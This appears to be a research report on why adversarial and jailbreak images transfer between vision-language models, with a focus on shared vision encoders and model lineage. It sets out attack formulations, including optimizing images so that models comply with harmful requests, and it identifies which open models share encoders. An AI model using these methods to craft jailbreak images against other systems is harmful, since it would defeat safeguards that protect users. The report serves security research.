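# Shared vision encoders and model lineage as predictors of adversarial image transfer

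## How vision-language models are built and how attack images transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a scanned receipt and ask for the total. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to cause a model to respond wrongly, such as by describing a dog as a car or giving help that it would normally refuse. To work out the alteration, the attacker needs a model whose inner workings are open, because the method relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the model's internal numbers. Sometimes the image also works on a second model that the attacker did not use to make it. This is called transfer, and it is the main worry for closed commercial systems, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

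Attack images transfer between some VLMs but not others, and one suspected reason is how developers build the models. Most developers take an existing vision network and an existing language model and train a connection between them, so VLMs from different developers can contain the same vision network or language model.

### One image, three parts

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM with one of the simplest designs. The same group's *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which is a good example.

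A picture enters LLaVA-1.5 at 336 by 336 pixels and goes first to the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder here is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide, 24 across and 24 down, and passes them through a stack of layers, 24 of them according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). LLaVA-1.5 takes the output of the last layer but one, as *OnceSelect* (2026) notes in its account of the set-up. What comes out is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, one for every square. This set of vectors is the image's embedding. (CLIP also produces a single summary vector for the whole picture, which it compares with captions. LLaVA works from the 576 instead.)

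The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and a different layout. A small network called the projector converts them. In LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers and stretches each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 in the smaller model; *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives 5,120 for a version with a larger language model. The language backbone, a chat model called Vicuna, then receives the 576 converted vectors alongside the words of the user's question and writes its answer one piece at a time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, put the whole chain in one line:

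$$y = L(M(f(I)), T)$$

where $I$ is the image, $T$ the text prompt, $f$ the encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language backbone and $y$ the answer.

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages, keeping the encoder's weights frozen throughout. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and language backbone together on 158,000 examples of conversations and questions about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes most of the backbone as frozen too, which does not match the original recipe but does match how some teams now adapt these models. For instance, the LLaVA experiments in *OnceSelect* leave the backbone's original weights unchanged and train small add-on matrices beside them. The encoder is also frozen in both of these accounts.

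The CLIP encoder inside a LLaVA model has exactly the same weights as the public release, so an attacker who has never seen the rest of the VLM may still have an exact copy of the part that processes the image. This is not true of every VLM. According to the LLaVA-1.5 paper, earlier models that used higher-resolution images mostly adapted the encoder to the new resolution during fine-tuning, so its weights no longer match the public ones it started from. "Encoder family" here means all encoders that descend from the same released weights, whether or not someone has trained them further, so the weights of two members may be identical or differ by any amount.

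### Two ways to compute an attack

The surrogate is the model whose gradients the attacker uses to make an image. The target, which many papers call the victim, is the model on which the attacker then tries that image. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define transferability as the ability of images made on the surrogate to fool the target.

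Researchers limit how much an attack can alter an image, since anyone can change a model's answer by swapping the picture. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$, usually caps the change to any single pixel, whose brightness computers store on a scale from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues use 16/255, the common choice for image classifiers, so no pixel value changes by more than 16 steps. Zhang and colleagues use 8/255.

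An *embedding attack* needs only a vision encoder. Write $f_S$ for the surrogate encoder, $\delta$ for the alteration and $R$ for some reference image. The attacker works with the distance between two embeddings:

$$d(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(f_S(I+\delta),\, f_S(R)\big), \qquad |\delta| \le \epsilon \text{ at every pixel}$$

When two vectors point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. In an embedding-disrupting attack, $R$ is the original image $I$, and the attacker maximizes the distance, which moves the encoder's output away from the original but not toward any chosen target. In an embedding-matching attack, $R$ is a picture of something else, and the attacker reduces the distance so that, for example, the encoder gives a photograph of an armchair an embedding similar to a sports car's.

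In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested two matching attacks. In the first, they generated an image from the chosen caption and moved the altered image's embedding towards that of the generated image. In the second, they moved it directly towards the caption's embedding, which is possible because CLIP places images and text in one space. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, similarity to the caption was 0.142 for the untouched image, 0.313 for the generated image, and 0.570 for the image altered to match the text. An altered image that scores far above an actual depiction of the caption probably exploits a quirk of that encoder, which other encoders may not share.

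Attacks of this type need no knowledge of the language model. *I See Dead People* (2023) emphasized this advantage and computed both targeted and untargeted attacks on a captioning system using only the image encoder.

An *output-optimised attack* runs through the whole VLM. The attacker picks the text that the model should produce and adjusts the image until that text becomes likely. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, did this with pairs of harmful requests $q_n$ and compliant answers $a_n$, lowering the negative log-likelihood of the answers:

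$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n}\log p\,(a_n \mid q_n, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $p$ is the probability that the VLM assigns to the answer. The sum is small when every chosen answer is probable. To attack several models with one image, attackers add this sum across all the models. *MirrorCheck* (2024) describes an untargeted attack that instead raises the negative log-likelihood of a given text.

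Dong and colleagues used both types of attack on Google's Bard chatbot in 2023, according to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024). They made some images by pushing embeddings away from those of the original and others by raising the likelihood of a target sentence. An embedding attack exploits only the surrogate's encoder, whereas an output-optimised attack can exploit any peculiarity of the encoder, the projector or the backbone, or of how the three fit together. There is therefore no reason to expect one rule of transfer to cover both.

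### The two conditions for transfer

For embedding attacks, Zhang and colleagues define transfer on a single case: an image, a prompt and a correct answer $y$. With $V$ marking the parts of the target model, the attack has transferred if

$$L_V\big(M_V(f_V(I+\delta)),\, T\big) \neq y$$

An attack image must meet two requirements to transfer. The alteration, computed on the surrogate's encoder, must also shift the output of the target's encoder, and that shift must persist through the projector and the language backbone and change the answer.

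If the two models contain the same frozen encoder, $f_V$ and $f_S$ are the same function. The first requirement is then met as long as both models feed the encoder the same pixels, because the target gets the same displacement that the attacker measured. Models that share an encoder don't always feed it the same pixels. A high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5, for example, cuts the picture into tiles and encodes each one separately, so an alteration computed on the whole picture reaches the encoder in pieces.

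A shared encoder helps much less with the second requirement. The backbone draws on some of the 576 vectors more than on others, and an attack can concentrate its changes on the ones that matter less. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of the picture that mattered most to LLaVA with the fifth that mattered most to a CLIP encoder of the type LLaVA uses, and found an overlap score of 0.112. Choosing both fifths at random would give a score of about 0.111.

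Transfer could also fail at the projector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared the internal vectors of several VLMs on 100 small test images.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that no two of the models had similar vectors after the projector, though models with a common language backbone had similar vectors again by its final layer. The paper attributes the failure of image attacks to transfer to the projector. This is plausible for output-optimised attacks, which may be tuned to one projector's layout, but weaker for embedding attacks. Each projector learned to convert the same encoder's vectors into a form its own backbone can use, and the outputs of two projectors can be very different yet both represent "sports car". If the encoder places the altered image among sports cars, either projector could pass that information on.

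### Why success rates do not compare

Nearly every study of transfer reports an attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that produce the effect the study counts as success. That effect differs a great deal from study to study.

The weakest criterion for a successful attack is that the model's answer changes. This is simple to check for a classifier, where Wang and colleagues count wrong labels. Captions are harder to score because one picture has many acceptable descriptions. Zhang and colleagues show a second VLM the clean image and the caption that the target model wrote for the altered one, and ask whether the caption could reasonably describe the clean image. If the second VLM answers no, they count the attack as successful. They compared four such judges on 100 examples and found that pairs agreed about 90% of the time, but they did not measure agreement with people in this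 comparison.

Making a model produce a chosen caption is harder than making it give any wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a CLIP score, the similarity between the model's response and the target caption, which has no threshold for success. *Chain of Attack* (2024) argues that such scores are not enough and adds a language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues also report a CLIP score, but theirs compares the response with the clean image, so a lower score means a better attack. The score barely changes even when attacks often succeed. On LLaVA, the average fell only from 0.315 to 0.297, with a success rate of 55.4%.

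Attacks that seek a harmful answer have to meet a different standard. The model must answer instead of refusing, and the answer must be useful to a wrongdoer. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, score responses on whether they were both harmful and helpful. A model could misdescribe every image without giving a single response that meets this standard.

Many headline numbers also leave out the rate on unaltered images. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness score before any attack was about 15% in one comparison and about 30% in another, so a score of 40% would be a large effect in the first and a small one in the second. The problem is worse in Zhang and colleagues' question-answering results, where their best attack raised LLaVA's rate from 51.2% on clean images to 64.2%. On image classification, the same attack raised the rate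 from 7.2% to 65.2%. The final rates are nearly the same, but the attack added 13 points in question answering and 58 in classification.

The paper defines success on these tasks as turning a correct answer into an incorrect one. Clean images would score zero under that definition, but they score above zero in the table, so the table seems to list plain error rates. If so, the question-answering attack overturned at least 27% of LLaVA's correct answers (13.0 of 48.8 points), which is respectable but lower than 64%.

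Even a stated perturbation budget can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' attack treats 8/255 as an average and allows larger changes in the regions that matter for the caption, so by their formula some pixels may change by more than 8/255. The other methods in the same table keep every pixel within that limit. Comparisons within one study, with the same target, task and scoring, are still much safer than comparisons between studies, and most of what we can learn about lineage comes from them.

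### Four relationships and one claim

Zhao and colleagues remark that transfer attacks depend heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are. Schaeffer and colleagues reach for the same word, and concede that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". There are at least four things it could mean:

- the two models use the same vision encoder;
- they use the same language backbone;
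- one descends from the other, or both descend from a common checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights);
- they learned from similar training data.

Vision-language models (VLMs) that share one component tend to share others. Four of the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues tested started from the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and untrained projector, and their training data overlapped. If an image transfers among those four, the result alone is not enough to determine which shared factor was responsible. That requires experiments that change one factor while holding the others fixed.

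The claim under test is that attacks on image embeddings transfer within an encoder family but rarely across families. The first of the two conditions makes transfer within a family likely, at least where the encoder stayed frozen, but the second means it could still fail. There is less reason to expect transfer across families to be rare. Nothing in the design of a VLM prevents two encoders with no common ancestor from having the same weaknesses if they were trained on similar pictures for a similar purpose.

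## Which vision encoders open models use and where they came from

Most open VLMs get their vision encoder from one of a few public releases. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, other groups then trained similar networks (OpenCLIP, EVA-CLIP), and Google released SigLIP and later SigLIP 2. All of them were trained on captioned images, but their datasets differ. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) lists the training data as OpenAI's private WIT for CLIP, the public LAION for EVA-CLIP, and Google's WebLI for SigLIP.

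Developers keep choosing these encoders because they work well. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models, making 210 VLMs. Encoders trained on captions scored highest, especially those from SigLIP 2 and from MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of CLIP. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared fewer encoders and chose SigLIP because it scored clearly higher than CLIP on scanned documents (31.3 against 24.9), while the two scored almost the same on general questions about photographs (62.9 and 61.5).

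### Twelve models and their encoders

ViT stands for vision transformer, the usual design for these encoders. The letter or number after it in an encoder's name gives the encoder's size, and "/14" means that it divides images into square patches 14 pixels wide. Table rows marked with an asterisk give the generally accepted account of a model. The other rows follow the developers' own reports, except for the starting point of Kimi K3's encoder, which third parties reported.

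| Model | Vision encoder | Starting weights | What training did to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI CLIP | Frozen |
| OpenFlamingo* | CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | OpenAI CLIP | Frozen |
| BLIP-2* | ViT-g/14, 224 pixels | EVA-CLIP | Frozen in pretraining |
| PaliGemma* | SigLIP SO-400M/14 | SigLIP | Further training inside the VLM |
| Gemma 3* | SigLIP 400M, 896 pixels | SigLIP | Fine-tuning beforehand, then frozen |
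| Keye-VL 1.5 | Native-resolution ViT | SigLIP 400M, 384 pixels | Continued training at native resolution |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | SigLIP SO-400M | Continued training at native resolution, then inside the VLM |
| Kimi K3 | MoonViT-V2 | None (random numbers) | Training from scratch with the language model |
| Qwen-VL* | ViT-bigG/14 | OpenCLIP | Further training inside the VLM, frozen in the last stage |
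| Qwen2.5-VL | Redesigned ViT | None (random numbers) | Training from scratch, then inside the VLM |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 SO-400M or Large | SigLIP 2 | Continued training at varying resolutions, then inside the VLM |
| InternVL3* | InternViT, 300M or 6B | InternViT | Further training inside the VLM |

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use closely related but not identical vision encoders. Both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but OpenFlamingo uses the 224-pixel version and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version. OpenAI made the 336-pixel version by training the 224-pixel one for one more pass over the data at the higher resolution, so an attacker who downloads the 224-pixel version doesn't have an exact copy of LLaVA-1.5's encoder.

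Papers often omit this sort of detail, and second-hand descriptions are a poor basis for claims about lineage. *ZSPAPrune* (2025), for example, gives LLaVA-1.5's encoder as ViT-L/14 with no resolution, and says that "end-to-end fine-tuning" followed the first training stage, which a reader could easily take to include the encoder. It also says that Qwen2.5-VL connects its encoder to the language model by cross-attention, but the Qwen team's own *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector in both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

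Google kept Gemma 3's encoder frozen while training the VLM, but had already fine-tuned it on visual-assistant tasks. The three Gemma 3 models that accept images therefore share an encoder that differs slightly from the public SigLIP. Google trained PaliGemma's encoder along with the rest of the VLM. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reused PaliGemma's recipe to compare encoders but froze them, noting that this has essentially no effect on quality. Benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to reveal whether a developer changed the encoder.

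### Old weights under new names, and the reverse

MoonViT is the vision encoder in Kimi-VL, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Both the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) and Moonshot's model card for the encoder, *MoonViT-SO-400M*, trace it to SigLIP SO-400M, a SigLIP encoder with roughly 400 million parameters. SigLIP expects images of a fixed size, so Moonshot interpolated its position embeddings, which tell the network where each patch sits in the image, and added a second positional encoding that handles large images better.

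Then it trained the encoder much further. The first stage used 2 trillion tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text and images) and combined SigLIP's own loss with a captioning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{siglip}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$$

MoonViT descends from SigLIP, with 4.4 trillion tokens of further training. After the first 2 trillion, 0.1 trillion were used to fit the encoder and projector to the language model, and the remaining 2.3 trillion to train the encoder and language model together. We can't determine from the records how many of SigLIP's weaknesses survived this training.

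Other developers have made smaller changes to SigLIP. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, started with the 384-pixel version, stretched its position numbers in a similar way and continued training with the SigLIP loss. VideoLLaMA 3's developers also adapted SigLIP to varying resolutions. The encoders in Kimi-VL, Keye-VL and VideoLLaMA 3 all come from SigLIP, even though they have different names or no name.

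The 300-million-parameter InternViT is reportedly a CLIP ViT-L/14 that its developers retrained to reproduce the outputs of a much larger InternViT. Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* (2025) starts from this encoder in all three of its sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. If the reported origin is right, Qianfan-VL and the smaller InternVL3 models belong to the same encoder family as LLaVA-1.5.

Conversely, an encoder with an old name can have new weights. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents its encoder, MoonViT-3D, as an extension of MoonViT to video, so MoonViT-3D very likely descends from SigLIP too. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, uses an encoder called MoonViT-V2. According to a third-party card for *MoonViT-V2*, the encoder started from random weights and was trained jointly with the language model to predict the next token. An independent set of *Kimi K3* research notes also says that Moonshot trained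 it from scratch.

The dimensions of the two networks support this. The original MoonViT produces vectors of 1,152 numbers, the same length that *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reports for the SigLIP encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model. MoonViT-V2 has a width of 1,024. Weights from a network of one width don't fit into a network of another unless someone cuts or converts them, so MoonViT-V2 can't be a simple continuation of MoonViT. (This doesn't prove that it started from random numbers, since another network could have the right width.)

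Other work already uses MoonViT-V2 or its design. *GroundAnything* (2026), a system for locating objects in images, combines MoonViT-V2, Kimi K3's encoder, with a language architecture from Alibaba's Qwen3. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) copies MoonViT-V2's depth, patch size and overall size for its experiments. Both papers name the same encoder, but copying a design doesn't make the weights related.

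Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models have changed encoders across versions, so the Qwen name alone doesn't identify the encoder. Qwen-VL started from OpenCLIP. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesigned encoder trained from scratch, beginning with a "CLIP pre-training" stage that uses CLIP's training method but not OpenAI's weights. For Qwen3-VL, the team replaced its custom encoder with SigLIP 2, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes. The team trained the official SigLIP 2 weights further at varying resolutions, froze the encoder for an alignment stage of 67 billion tokens, and then trained the entire model on about 2.1 trillion more tokens.

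Models in the Qwen3-VL series don't all use the same vision encoder. The 2B and 4B versions use the 300-million-parameter SigLIP 2 Large, and the bigger ones use SO-400M by default. A transfer test from Qwen3-VL-4B to Qwen3-VL-8B therefore involves two encoders with separate weights, so it is not a test of transfer between models that share an encoder.

### Five grades of kinship

These cases call for finer distinctions than "same encoder" and "different encoder". Five grades cover most pairs of VLMs:

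1. *Identical weights.* Both VLMs contain the same encoder, number for number. Two VLMs built on the 336-pixel CLIP, both with the encoder frozen, are an example.
2. *Continued weights.* One encoder comes from the other through further training, or both come from a common ancestor, as with Kimi-VL and Keye-VL.
3. *Same method, different data.* The developers used the same loss and the same general kind of network, but trained separately on other images. OpenAI's CLIP and the OpenCLIP encoder from which Qwen-VL started are related in this way.
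4. *Same objective only.* Both encoders learned to match images with captions, but the loss function and usually the data differ, as with CLIP and SigLIP.
5. *None.* The encoders have no common weights and learned different tasks. CLIP has this relationship to MoonViT-V2, and to DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

Two encoders belong to the same family only if they have identical or continued weights. Yang and colleagues use "family" more loosely. Their SigLIP 2 family has 15 entries, including networks of quite different sizes, which can't all be copies of one set of weights. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are also separate families under the strict definition. SigLIP 2 keeps the basic SigLIP loss but adds other training tasks, so the pair falls somewhere between the third and fourth grades.

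Encoders that continue training from another encoder's weights vary widely in how much further training they receive. The difference is one extra pass over the data between the two CLIP resolutions, but trillions of tokens between SigLIP and MoonViT. If a transfer study reports only "same family", readers can't tell how much training separates the encoders.

The grades also don't capture cases in which one encoder was trained on another's outputs. EVA-CLIP, the encoder in BLIP-2, started from a network trained to reproduce the features of OpenAI's CLIP. It has none of CLIP's weights and is graded as the same method with different data, but it may resemble CLIP more than that grade suggests.

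Encoder sharing is easiest to study when the weights are identical. Yang and colleagues froze the encoder throughout training, so each of their 70 encoders appears unchanged in three VLMs with different language backbones. These models would suit a transfer experiment that varies the backbone while keeping the encoder fixed. The encoders also include MetaCLIP networks of the same design trained on either 400 million or 2.5 billion image-caption pairs, which would help isolate the effect of training data.

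### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed very little about the encoders in their commercial models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture from its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. Google said in its first Gemini report that the model's handling of images drew on earlier Google research systems, but didn't identify an encoder or its starting weights. Anthropic's model cards include Claude's results on visual tasks but don't describe the network that processes the image. None of the three is known to have named the encoder in a current flagship model.

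The encoders these companies have released openly may not reveal which ones their closed models use. Google uses SigLIP in its open models and OpenAI invented CLIP, but Gemini and OpenAI's closed models may use something else. Developers sometimes switch encoders between generations. Moonshot went from a SigLIP descendant to an unrelated encoder in one generation, and Alibaba's team has repeatedly changed the encoder it starts from. A closed model may also have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* includes designs in which a simple conversion step feeds image patches straight into the main network.

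Without disclosure, nobody outside the company can assign a closed model to any of the five grades. Suppose an adversarial image made using CLIP fools a commercial model. The model might contain a descendant of CLIP, in which case the attack stayed within a family, or something unrelated, in which case it crossed between families. The success therefore can't count for or against the claim that attacks rarely cross families. Inferring a shared encoder from the success would be circular, because the inference assumes that claim is true.

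This also limits what we can predict about closed models from earlier work on open ones. Zhang and colleagues note that most studies of encoder-based attacks assume the target uses the same encoder as the surrogate or a very similar one. Anyone can check that assumption for LLaVA-1.5 by reading its documentation, but only the developer can check it for a commercial model.

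## What theory predicts when two models share an encoder

Suppose two VLMs contain the same frozen encoder and prepare images for it in the same way. Write $P$ for the preparation (resizing, cropping and rescaling the pixel values), with $S$ for the surrogate and $V$ for the target as before. Then for any alteration $\delta$,

$$f_V\big(P_V(I+\delta)\big) = f_S\big(P_S(I+\delta)\big)$$

because both sides are the same calculation. The projector, the backbone and the VLM's training data don't appear in it, so an embedding attack computed on the public encoder meets the first condition for transfer completely. This covers a lot of models, since CLIP typically enters VLMs as a frozen encoder, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026).

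If an embedding-matching attack gave the altered image exactly the same embedding as the reference picture, the projector and backbone would receive the same input as if a user had uploaded the reference picture. The VLM would then answer as if it had seen that picture, whatever its projector and backbone, so the attack would also meet the second condition. Real attacks only get close to the reference embedding, so the rest of the model can still affect the answer. An embedding-disrupting attack has no reference embedding to match. It may move the image's embedding into a region that no ordinary photograph reaches, where two backbones could react differently.

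### What breaks the equality

Ordinary resizing can disrupt transfer even when two models share an encoder. Suppose an attacker alternately brightens and darkens pixels by 8 steps in a checkerboard pattern, and the target model halves the image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. Each block contains two brightened and two darkened pixels, so the changes cancel out. Most attack patterns are less regular and would partly survive, but the encoder would still not receive the pixels that the attacker optimized. Cropping and tiling also change the encoder's input.

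The target may also use a different output of the encoder from the one the attacker optimized. Two encoders with identical weights still agree at every layer when they receive the same pixels, but the attack may not change the output that the target uses. For example, an attack on CLIP's summary vector doesn't have to change the 576 patch vectors that LLaVA-1.5 takes from one layer earlier. It must change something in that earlier layer, since the last layer computes the summary from it, but some of the change can be in the position that carries the summary, which LLaVA discards. An attacker who knows which layer the target uses can avoid the problem by optimizing that layer.

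Further training changes the function $f_V$, so the two sides of the equation are at best approximately equal. A few steps of fine-tuning should leave most of the displacement intact, but the argument gives no way to calculate how many steps are too many. The kind of training matters too. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) examines transfer between the original CLIP and variants adapted to particular tasks, and reports that existing attacks do not work well on both coarse and fine-grained tasks.

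### One embedding, two reactions

An output-optimized attack can fail on a second model even when nothing breaks the equality. The following example is invented, and much simpler than any real VLM. The shared encoder turns an image into just two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Everything after the encoder boils down to a single score, and a model reports a dog when its score is above zero:

$$s_A = z_1 + 5z_2, \qquad s_B = z_1 - 5z_2$$

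A clean photograph of a dog has the embedding $(1, 0)$, so both models score it 1 and both report a dog. The attacker has access to model A only and wants to bring its score down to −1. Here are two ways to do it:

| Embedding | Distance moved | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), clean image | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.4) | 0.4 | −1 | 3 |

Both changes have the same effect on A's score, but the second is only a fifth as long. If the two numbers are equally easy to move by altering pixels, an attacker with a tight perturbation budget will produce something close to the second change. Model B receives the same embedding and becomes *more* confident that it sees a dog. An embedding-matching attack towards a cat picture at $(-1, 0)$ would have fooled both models, because it doesn't use A's score and so can't exploit the large weight A puts on $z_2$.

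For small changes there is a general version. Let $J$ be the table of how much each number in the embedding moves when each pixel changes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions in embedding space that raise the two models' scores fastest. If the attacker limits the total squared change to the pixels and picks the best alteration for A, its effect on B as a fraction of its effect on A is about

$$r = \frac{a^\top J J^\top b}{a^\top J J^\top a}$$

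In the toy example, with $J$ as the identity, $a = (1, 5)$ and $b = (1, -5)$, so $r = (1-25)/(1+25) \approx -0.92$. The attack raises B's score nearly as fast as it lowers A's. A shared frozen encoder gives both models the same $J$, but it does not align $a$ and $b$, which depend on the projector and the backbone.

An attacker could try to fix this by attacking both models at once. The two scores sum to $2z_1$, so $z_2$ cancels and only the change that fools both models remains. But this works so well because the embedding in this example has only two numbers. LLaVA-1.5's embedding has 576 × 1,024, or about 590,000, which leaves much more room for an alteration that fools every model in the attacker's collection by exploiting the quirks of each. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly suggested that their own attempts failed because an image gives the optimizer too many degrees of freedom.

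### Identical models with different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, the October 2025 paper that attributes failed transfer to the projector, also contains a more ambitious theory. A revised version appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*. The researchers wanted to explain why jailbreak images (images that get a model to comply with harmful requests) had mostly failed to transfer in tests on more than 40 VLMs, even though text jailbreaks often transfer between language models and altered images often transfer between image classifiers.

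The paper's theory divides attacks into two kinds. A *data-space* attack changes the input that every model receives, such as the words of a prompt. A *representation-space* attack changes the vectors inside a model. According to the theory, data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models arrange their internal vectors in similar ways, which the paper calls geometric alignment.

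The proof uses two very simple models. The first turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and scores it with a fixed list of weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second holds the same information in rotated coordinates. Its internal vector is $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where the matrix $Q$ is a rotation (strictly, it may also be a reflection), and its weights are $\tilde w = Q^\top w$, which undoes the rotation. The two models give the same score for every possible input:

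$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)$$

Any change to $x$ therefore has the same effect on both, and data-space attacks transfer perfectly. Now let the attacker bypass the input and add a vector $d$ straight to the internal vector. The first model's score changes by $w\cdot d$ and the second's by $w\cdot Qd$. If $d$ may have length at most $\epsilon$, the best choice for attacking the first model points along $w$, so $d = \epsilon\, w/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing the effect on the second model by the effect on the first gives

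$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\angle(w, Qw)$$

Whether the attack transfers depends entirely on the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. When $Q$ leaves $w$ unchanged, $R$ is 1 and the full effect transfers. At a right angle the attack has no effect on the second model, and at larger angles it has the opposite of its intended effect.

For a rotation picked at random, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and in a space with many dimensions almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. The average of $R$ is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{H}$. In 1,024 dimensions, the length of the patch vectors in LLaVA-1.5, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. An attack that moves the first model's score by 100 points would typically move the second model's by about 3, in the wrong direction half the time. The researchers also bound the chance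 of a lucky rotation:

$$\Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{H-1}{2}\,t^2\Big)$$

With $H = 1{,}024$, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives, in either direction, is at most 1.2%.

The researchers concede that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation, but networks can also differ by less. Two VLMs with the same frozen encoder have the same coordinates at the encoder's output, so $Q$ is the identity and $R$ would be 1 there. The coordinates may differ after the projectors, which each developer trains separately.

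### Tests of the theory

The classifier experiments follow the proof closely. The researchers made universal attacks, which apply the same alteration to every image, and compared altering the pixels with altering an inner layer. The pixel attacks fooled other classifiers about as often as the attacked classifier, or slightly less often. The inner-layer attacks fooled the attacked classifier as well as the pixel attacks did, but failed on other classifiers of the same architecture.

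For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sets of vectors (80 here) that go before the user's request but don't correspond to any words. They optimized each soft prompt to make one model comply with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, then inserted the same vectors into other models. A model built for vectors of 4,096 numbers can't process vectors of 5,120, so they sorted eight models into three groups by vector length and tested within each group. The optimization was unstable and often failed even on the attacked model, and when it worked, the attack almost never transferred.

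In the next test, the most useful one for questions of lineage, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on a relative as on the model they came from. They also fed the same texts to pairs of models and measured the cosine similarity between their internal vectors, which was above 0.9 for every pair of relatives and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models.

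(They also computed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, another measure of similarity between networks, but it ignores rotations and so can't detect the difference that the proof is about. It reached 0.99 for some of the unrelated pairs as well.)

These 13 models share both their coordinates and most of their behavior, so the experiment can't separate the two. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning on this scale leaves a network's coordinates almost unchanged. If vision encoders behave the same way, a lightly adapted encoder should still react to an embedding attack much as the original does. But 800 steps of fine-tuning are weak evidence about an encoder like MoonViT, which had trillions of tokens of further training after SigLIP.

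The VLM experiments are harder to interpret. One used Prismatic, a research suite of VLMs with varied encoders and backbones. The researchers searched for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, made a pair of these models comply, and then tried it on 14 others. Every such attack transferred to other VLMs, though the success rate varied by target. But the models received no images, so their encoders and projectors were not used, and the experiment mostly confirms what earlier work had found about text attacks on language models.

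In another experiment, the researchers took the projector's output vectors for an image, optimized them against the language backbone alone, and inserted the result at the same point in other VLMs. These attacks did transfer, so the researchers conclude that the backbones are similar enough for transfer and that the projector is what prevents it.

Inserting the vectors bypasses the target's encoder and projector, but an attacker who can only upload a picture must go through both. The result shows that some backbones respond similarly to the same injected vectors. That would be unsurprising for VLMs built on the same language model, since their backbones are related in the same way as the 13 Llama models. The result doesn't show whether any picture could produce the required vectors in both VLMs.

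The paper's account of this experiment is also not quite consistent. The abstract describes the result as transfer between VLMs whose geometries match after the projector, but in the similarity measurements in the body, no pair of VLMs had similar vectors at that point.

The ICLR version makes a stronger causal claim, that aligning the representation spaces restores transfer, both for jailbreak images on VLMs and for attacks on the inner vectors of language models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides supporting evidence from text, using 33 jailbreaks on 20 open language models. Transfer was more likely when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts and when the jailbreak was strong on the source model. The researchers then trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts only. This made the two models more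 similar, and transfer increased.

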